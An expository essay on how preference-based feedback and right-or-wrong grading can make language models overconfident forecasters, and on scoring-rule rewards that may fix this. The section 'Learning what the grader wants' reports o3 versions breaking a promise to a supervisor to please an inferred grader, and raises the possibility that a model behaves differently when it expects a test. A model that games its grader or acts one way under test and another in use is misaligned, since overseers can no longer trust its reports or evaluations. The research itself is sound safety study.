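The forecast of 100% has the worse average score but wins 70% of the comparisons. The reward model has no access to the outcome, so its best fit over many such bills matches that win rate. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives the 100% answer a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

A comparison discards the size of the error. The certain forecast wins by 0.09 when the bill passes and loses by 0.51 when it fails, but each result counts as one comparison in the data.

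Of any two different forecasts, the higher one wins if the event happens and the lower one wins if it doesn't, so 71% beats 70% exactly as often as 100% beats 70%. The accurate rater and the rater who grades by distance always make the same choices, because the forecast closer to the outcome also has the smaller squared error. The fact that the Brier score is proper makes no difference when the data record only the winner.

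In forecasting competitions, forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one, as Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Two forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the better score. One believes an event has an 80% chance, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90% while the second still reports 90%, the first can expect to win 80% of the time. Some competitors do think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors'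 likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

A language model can do this without planning to. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that people can also respond to bad incentives without meaning to. Those whose habits suit the incentives rise to the top of the rankings, and others treat flawed scores as sound feedback and learn from them. Reinforcement learning similarly makes a policy's high-scoring answers more likely, even when the scores are flawed.

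Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained forecasters on comparisons of this type, using resolved events instead of raters. They had two small models each write a pair of forecasts for thousands of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and ranked each pair by distance from the outcome. They then trained the models on only these rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

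The forecasts got better on average, but their scores also spread out. On 2,300 later questions, the mean Brier score of one model, Phi-4, improved from 0.221 to 0.200, while a control version trained on randomly ordered pairs scored 0.214. Phi-4's share of very good scores (below 0.05) rose from 21% to 36%, and its share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The other model showed the same pattern.

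More extreme forecasts would produce this spread, as the arithmetic predicts. They would also improve the accuracy of a model that was initially underconfident, and better reasoning by itself would produce more forecasts close to the right answer. The experiment shows that training on rankings alone can improve forecasts, at least for a while, but it does not establish how much of the change was exaggeration.

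### The outcome as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The comparisons show that most users prefer other content, but not that the majority would barely mind reading about the grant while the minority badly needs it.

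Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of answers ranks the answers by their Borda count. This measure, from voting theory, is the probability that an answer beats another answer, averaged over the other answers.

For forecasts that people compare after resolution, the outcome is the hidden context. Let F be the share of candidate forecasts that are lower than p. If the event happens, p beats that share of its rivals. If it doesn't, p beats the remaining 1 − F. Ignoring ties, the Borda count is

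qF + (1 − q)(1 − F) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)F.

With q = 0.7 this is 0.3 + 0.4F, which is largest for the highest available forecast. Like the expected distance, it is linear, but in the forecast's rank instead of its value.

Hidden context is often harmless. They also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. Forecasts meet neither condition, because the same outcome determines the scores of both answers, and it changes the scores of extreme forecasts more. The Brier score of a 70% forecast varies by 0.40 depending on the outcome, and that of a 100% forecast varies by 1.

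Hidden context does not always favour extremes. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and each option above that was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value rose across the whole range, but the learned reward followed the Borda count, which is only about one half for the double-or-nothing options, so comparisons undervalued those gambles. An extreme forecast about a likely event is also a gamble, but it usually wins by a little and sometimes loses by a lot, so comparisons overvalue it.

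A better algorithm would not solve the general problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) similarly show in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model, because correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake each count as one win.

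Recording the size of the difference helps. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much raters would pay to replace one answer with the other. A model trained on these amounts had 56% less squared error in predicting held-out amounts than a model trained only on raters' choices. Raters reported that the extra question added only about 6–10% to their time.

For resolved forecasts, a developer can compute the difference without asking anyone. The 100% forecast gains 0.09 in 70% of cases and loses 0.51 in the other 30%, an average loss of 0.09. A reward model fitted to these differences by least squares would put the honest answer ahead. (Group normalisation, which rescales rewards before the policy learns from them, can lose the size of an error in a similar way.)

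A lottery can also preserve this information. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner always gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest, and propose drawing the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. With two answers, the first could win with a probability of one half plus half its lead in Brier score. The 100% forecast would then win 54.5% of the time when the bill passes and 24.5% of the time when it fails, or 45.5% overall. The labels would be much noisier but would favour the right answer on average.

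### More raters and more labels

More data does not remove a systematic error, and the comparison between 70% and 100% is an extreme example. Increasing the number of resolved questions from a thousand to a hundred thousand would shrink the standard error of the 100% answer's lead from 0.07 to 0.007 but leave the lead at 0.85. Extra raters wouldn't help either, because accurate raters who know the outcome all make the same choice.

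Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of a bias that is present in only some of the labels. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels reduces this effect only if it raises the share that comes from unbiased raters.

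Raters who work in the same place under the same rules may also make correlated errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift of three points but makes it harder to measure. Nobody has measured the correlation among raters of language models, so the figure of 48 only shows how much it could matter.

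In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and tested it by reversing some of the labels in its training data. The model became less certain as the share of reversed labels rose towards half. Beyond half, it became more certain again, but of the reversed preferences. A reward model's uncertainty can therefore show that raters disagree, but not that most of them are wrong.

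When raters have different biases, the biases partly cancel out, and how much they cancel depends on whether raters grade forecasts or choose between them. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and that 60% of raters believe 75% while 40% believe 99%. If each rater grades forecasts by squared distance from their own belief, the forecast with the best average grade is the average belief, 84.6%, which is closer to the truth than either group's belief. If raters instead choose between pairs of forecasts, 75% beats every other forecast in at least 60% of comparisons. With candidate forecasts spread evenly between 50% and 100%, 75% also has the highest Borda count, so the fitted reward peaks there and the minority has no effect on which forecast gets the highest reward. Hiring raters with varied biases therefore works better with grades than with choices, and only if the biases happen to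 balance.

### How far the policy follows the reward

So far the model has adopted whichever forecast earned the most reward. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far it moves toward that forecast. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by Δr, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(Δr/β).

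Suppose that before training, a policy outputs "100%" one time in ten and "70%" otherwise, and that a reward model trained on the accurate rater's choices scores "100%" 0.85 higher than "70%".

| Penalty β | Factor on the odds of "100%" | Share of answers that say "100%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.8% |

Small biases grow in the same way. The three-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example gives an answer a lead of only 0.12, but with β = 0.1 that more than triples its odds. Turtel and colleagues also used 0.1 for the β in DPO, which has the same role. Their forecasters did not end up giving probabilities of 0 or 1 on every question. However, the formula describes the end point of training, and they trained for only four or five passes over the data, until accuracy levelled off. DPO itself also leads to overconfident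 output probabilities, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), because it fits only relative preferences between answers. These are the model's internal probabilities, which can differ from the ones it states.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to study a different bias, models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. It shows that weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common if the starting model's answers that show it tend to get higher reward. The size of the change also depends on how varied the starting model's answers are. A forecasting policy that never gives "100%" therefore can't learn to give it from this process, but if a policy gives it half the time, the process can easily change how often it does so.

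They tested the prediction on questions that contained a user's mistake, generating 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the model agree with mistakes more often on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest. The same selection would affect forecasts. If one in ten of a model's forecasts is "100%" and the reward model scores that forecast highest, picking the best of 16 yields "100%" about 81% of the time.

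Optimising a biased reward can improve a model's forecasts before making them worse. Suppose the rater who likes confidence is used to train a model that starts out saying 50% about events with a true chance of 70%. Training moves the model towards 80%. Its forecasts improve until they reach 70% and then get worse, but even at 80% they are better than at the start, with an excess Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.04. A well-chosen penalty could stop the model at 70%, but would stop it too early or too late on other questions. Nobody can find the right penalty by looking at the reward, because it rises all the way to 80%.

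Experiments with reward models show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against them. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rises in proportion to the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then declines. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance, so its main use in that setup was to limit the distance. When Sun and colleagues trained a policy with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, its win rate also rose and then fell, peaking around step 600.

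These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels, and in the 2022 study that source was correct by definition. When the labels come from biased raters, the raters' approval might keep rising while the forecaster's calibration gets worse, so a developer who tracked only approval would not see the decline.

Developers can also target one bias directly, for example by subtracting a penalty for high stated confidence, but experience with answer length suggests caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training strongly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the comparison data, and argues that correcting a single bias can lead training to favor other features that raters like. A policy that can no longer gain by raising its number from 70% to 80% might keep the 70% and use more assured wording in the surrounding text.

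## The case that human feedback makes models miscalibrated

Raters who favour confidence could make a model overconfident, and many people think this has already happened. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters like helpful, thorough and polished answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty, so the reward favours "confident fluency over epistemic restraint". In DeVilling's example, a model with no access to shipping data tells a customer that a package should arrive within three to five business days. On this view the model is working as trained, because a definite answer earned more reward than "I don't know".

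The essay offers an argument and no new data. For the argument to hold, raters must dislike uncertainty, the reward model must learn that preference, and the trained model must become overconfident as a result. The second step is hard to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels come without reasons, so a reward model can reproduce raters' bad habits without anyone seeing what drives its scores.

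### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with preference training and other reinforcement learning.

Calibration often gets worse during post-training. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares seven Gemma and Qwen base models with their post-trained versions on a harder exam. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy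 plus its ECE. For the largest Gemma model, that would mean an average confidence of about 96% with an accuracy of 48%.

Part of the miscalibration comes from formatting. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that post-training raised ECE by 13.1% on average across six pairs of models, and that formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7%. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. That paper attributes the loss of calibration partly to human feedback and partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which would encourage guessing even without human raters.

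*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base version of Mistral-7B with an SFT version and a version that had also gone through DPO, known as Zephyr. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss function, which is not a proper loss. The comparison isolates preference training, but the preference labels came from GPT-4, not human raters.

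Preference training can produce overconfidence even from sensible ratings. Suppose a calibrated model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and raters prefer A because it is more likely to be right. Suppose also that the reward model scores A one point higher than B. With a penalty β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, so the model now answers A 92% of the time, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier reports that RLHF "collapses" a model's output distribution in this way.

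This calculation, like OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, concerns the model's internal probabilities rather than the ones it states. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that the confidence RLHF models stated was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities. A rise in ECE after post-training is therefore weak evidence about how post-training affects stated forecasts, and even weaker evidence that raters caused the change.

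### Hedges in the preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the raters' influence directly, first by comparing GPT-3 and Llama 2 models at different stages of training. The base models used more hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") than expressions of certainty, or "strengtheners" ("I'm 100% certain it's…"). The RLHF models used more strengtheners than hedges. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning still resembled the base model, so the reversal seemed to come from RLHF.

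They then searched for the same phrases in the four sets of comparison data used to train a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters did not prefer strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the texts they rejected. In direct comparisons, plain text won 9% more often than text with a strengthener. Hedged text won 8% less often than text with a strengthener and 9% less often than plain text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

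An experiment in the same paper suggests that strengtheners add nothing because a plain statement already sounds confident. Participants in a trivia game saw how an AI assistant began its answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on "I'm certain it's…" and on a plain "It's…" equally often, nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

The bias in the data is small. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, the shares in the table imply that a hedged text was chosen about 47% of the time. Training with a low β could still turn this three-point bias into a large drop in hedging. But the data don't show that the hedges caused the rejections. Writers hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged texts were probably worse on average in other ways, and raters may have been reacting to that. One of the four datasets was also synthetic.

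The reward model penalized hedges much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Read as Bradley–Terry rewards, these scores imply that raters would choose a plain opening over a hedged one more than 99% of the time, far above their actual preference. The unfinished answers may have exaggerated the gap, since the reward model was trained on complete texts, but on this evidence it amplified whatever bias it learned from the raters.

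A dislike of hedging words is only indirectly relevant to forecasts. A forecast such as "There is a 70% chance that the bill will pass" expresses uncertainty as a number, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept numerical probabilities but penalise phrases like "I'm not sure".

### How reward models score stated confidence

Leng and colleagues moved from hedging words to numbers. They used RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better, and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They tested reward models in four conditions:

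- the original pairs, without scores
- the better answer with a high score against the same answer with a low score
- the worse answer with a high score against the same answer with a low score
- the better answer with a low score against the worse answer with a high one.

The reward models usually picked the better answer when the answers had no confidence scores, so generally poor judgment does not fully explain why they preferred high confidence even in worse answers.

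One objection is that this preference may be an artefact. Comparison data seldom includes stated confidence, so a reward model may treat an unfamiliar high number at the end of an answer as a good mark. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction and left only the scores, the preference persisted but weakened, so the prompt accounted for some of it.

Hedging words are a fairer test because they are common in reward models' training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and the top model in a current ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers without changing the content, so the hedged answers were no worse in substance. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the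 models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

The researchers reduced this bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers and removing it. The reward models then favoured hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on questions they had got right, so they evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had masked.

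Reward models do penalise uncertainty, at least in words, but they may not have learned the full penalty from people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, and compared the preferences of reward models with those of human judges. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with the judges' preferences (−0.12) and a positive correlation with those of a reward model trained largely on such preference data (+0.36). The reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of judges in about 40% of pairs, and in more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. A developer who finds a bias in a reward model therefore can't assume that the raters share it, and replacing the raters might not remove it.

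### Training a model on these rewards

Leng and colleagues also trained models, which makes their paper the most complete test of the argument. They started from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran one version of the training with ordinary prompts and another with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's tendency to favor high confidence scores could affect training.

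They proposed two repairs. PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers attach high and low confidence scores to both answers in each comparison pair and fine-tune the reward model with the loss

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward for an answer with a given score. The loss is low when the reward model prefers high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

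PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r̂ for what is left, and then uses

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where Δ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, set to 2. If an answer's reward is one point above average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it is one point below average, the signs are reversed.

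The table shows the ECE of the stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answered without showing its reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | Professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.093 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.096 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
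| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

The paper states that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. Across six datasets and two prompt styles, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, probably because the model became more accurate while its confidence was already near the maximum. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which implies that average confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%. On Mistral-7B, most changes in ECE were smaller than 0.02.

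The version that asked for confidence supports the argument better. Its ECE was higher than before training in all four columns, and higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA its accuracy and ECE add up to 99.7%, so it must have stated nearly full confidence almost every time. The results for Mistral-7B were mixed, but Llama3-8B does seem to have learned the reward model's preference once training asked it to state its confidence.

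Both repairs lowered ECE, though a gap of 0.35 on TruthfulQA is still very large. Raising w in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but slightly reduced scores on two tests of general helpfulness. Combining the two repairs worked no better than using one.

PPO-C also has a flaw that its ECE does not reveal. Suppose an answer has a probability q of scoring one point above average and otherwise scores one point below. The expected adjustment is then 2(2q − 1)(s − 0.5), which is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence to state is 100% whenever q is above one half. The same is true under a rater who grades by distance from the outcome. Fully optimised, PPO-C would teach a model to state only 0 or 10. The trained models may have improved because their training stopped well short of that point.

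For forecasting, the bigger problem is that both repairs treat the preferred answer as the correct one. PPO-M teaches high confidence in whatever the raters chose, and PPO-C in whatever the reward model scores above average. Leng and colleagues noticed part of this problem in mathematics data, where the chosen and rejected answers sometimes reached the same solution by different methods, so they kept only pairs with a large difference in quality. That filter works when one answer is clearly right, but when raters choose between forecasts of 70% and 95% in April, neither is right or wrong yet. If they choose 95% because it sounds expert, PPO-M would teach the reward model to score that forecast higher when it comes with high stated confidence.

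### OptimismBench and the direction of the change

If post-training passes on a bias that most people share, it should push different companies' models in roughly the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, provide evidence on this. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. Their measure, called Skew, is

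Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Of 16 recent models, 14 had a positive Skew, which the paper calls optimism. The highest was +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had a negative Skew. When a scenario stated the relevant base rate, all the models repeated it and the Skew disappeared.

Skew measures how far a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100%, so "optimism" is the wrong name for it. The formula can be rewritten as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure alike. A hopeful model that gives every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure has a Skew of zero, while one that gives 70% and 15% has a Skew of −15 and counts as a pessimist. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average chance of about 57% and failure about 56%, for a Skew of about 13.

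The measure is still useful here because a positive Skew means a model overestimates whichever event the question names. Raters could plausibly teach models to do this. In Bagchi and Ince's studies, people thought better of forecasters who gave higher probabilities, whatever the event, so raters with the same preference would push both numbers up.

To see what post-training does, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions.

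| Model | Skew of base version | Skew of chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

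After post-training, skew rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models. Post-training also did not consistently make the probabilities more or less coherent. Incoherence moved closer to zero in five of the eleven models and further away in six.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human raters share a preference for high numbers and that every model trained on their feedback learns it. Differences between the companies' training methods evidently mattered more than anything their raters had in common. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as untested hypotheses, that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, and that Gemma 2 learned from a larger model's conversational answers.

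The results don't rule out an effect from raters either. Companies give their raters different instructions, so raters at one company might reward bold probabilities while raters at another penalize them. Much of post-training also involves no raters. The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it appears, because models in the same family share most of their training and are not independent tests. The base versions of the two Llama-3.1 models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time. And because the scenarios are invented, the probabilities can't be checked for accuracy, so a model with a Skew of zero could still be badly overconfident.

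### Learning what the grader wants

In most versions of the argument, a model picks up a fixed habit of sounding confident. A model might instead learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

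They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

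A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when the grader wanted honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The grader's influence also grew during training in a separate test with harmless choices of coding style, while results for conflicts between users and company leaders, which involved no grader, changed comparatively little.

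The grader in these experiments was an automated program and the tasks involved code and honesty, so the results are not direct evidence about human raters or probabilities. But they give more reason to worry that a model like the late version of o3, if it had learned that raters reward bold forecasts, might give them even when its developers tell it they want calibrated ones. It might also give calibrated forecasts in a test it expects to be graded with a Brier score and bolder ones when it expects a person to judge them, so the test would miss the problem.

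### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested the central case directly, by having raters compare numerical forecasts of real events, training a reward model on their choices, and checking whether a model trained on that reward becomes overconfident. Price and Stone's participants preferred the overconfident adviser, but nobody trained a model on their choices.

The experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could take recently resolved questions, recruit raters who didn't know the outcomes, and show them pairs of answers that differed only in the stated probability. They could then train a model on the raters' choices and score it on other resolved questions to see whether its calibration had changed. A second model, trained with the same algorithm on randomly labelled pairs, would show how much of the change came from the algorithm rather than the raters.

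## The case for scoring rules in place of raters' approval

A model can become overconfident even if no rater ever sees its answers, because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns an average reward of 0.1, "I don't know" earns 0, and admitting that the answer is a guess adds nothing. If such rewards are the main cause of overconfidence, better raters won't fix it, and the developer has to change the reward so that the model scores highest on average by reporting its actual confidence.

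### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can't infer arbitrary facts such as birthdays from patterns in its pretraining text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some uncertainty is therefore unavoidable, and later training affects how the model handles it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

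Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know", so abstaining is never the best response when any answer has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade this way. A model that admits uncertainty will score lower on them than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, so developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

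They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when q is above t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because developers can neglect a separate test of hallucination while they compete on everything else.

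Kalai and colleagues base their case on incentives and a survey of benchmarks, and they didn't train models to test it. Raters could share the blame under their argument, because a rater who marks down "I'm not sure" has much the same effect as a benchmark that gives it zero. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

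### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%. Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September,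 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it used an older set of questions, so the 51% isn't comparable with the later 59%.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. If it answered every question, got 90% of them right and said "90%" each time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, calculated by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. It gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. The rates do show that leading models still often give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. This isn't inevitable, since the Gemini models rarely do it, but the rates can't show which part of training made the difference.

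Artificial Analysis has also moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues want. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the firm's main index, and avoiding wrong guesses for another 5%. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those, it gets 12 points, 7 for accuracy and 5 for never guessing wrongly. If it guesses, its accuracy rises to 77.5%, but its hallucination rate is 100%, so it gets only 7.75 points. Guessing still helps on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that also counts for 10% of the index and grades answers only as right or wrong.

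### Adding a Brier score to the reward

A penalty with a single threshold tells a model when to answer but not how confident to say it is. Damani and colleagues reward the stated confidence itself, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence s between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer against the key and sets c to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

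R = c − (s − c)²,

that is, the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The RLCR reward is closely related to the threshold penalty because it applies a confidence target at every threshold at once. Suppose the grader draws t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if s is above t, giving 2(1 − t) points if it is right and −2t if it is wrong. The penalty is again t/(1 − t) times the prize. Averaged over all values of t, the score is 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward.

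Damani and colleagues prove two things about a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is the true chance that the answer is right, and among answers with honest confidence, the best is the one most likely to be right. The combined reward therefore doesn't encourage a model to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of zero, even though doing so would earn a perfect Brier score.

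The proof follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, (s − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer is right. Subtracting this from the expected right-or-wrong reward, q, leaves

q² − (s − q)².

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when s = q. An honest model then earns q², which grows with q, so it should choose its most probable answer. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Another answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

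### Why the scoring rule must be bounded

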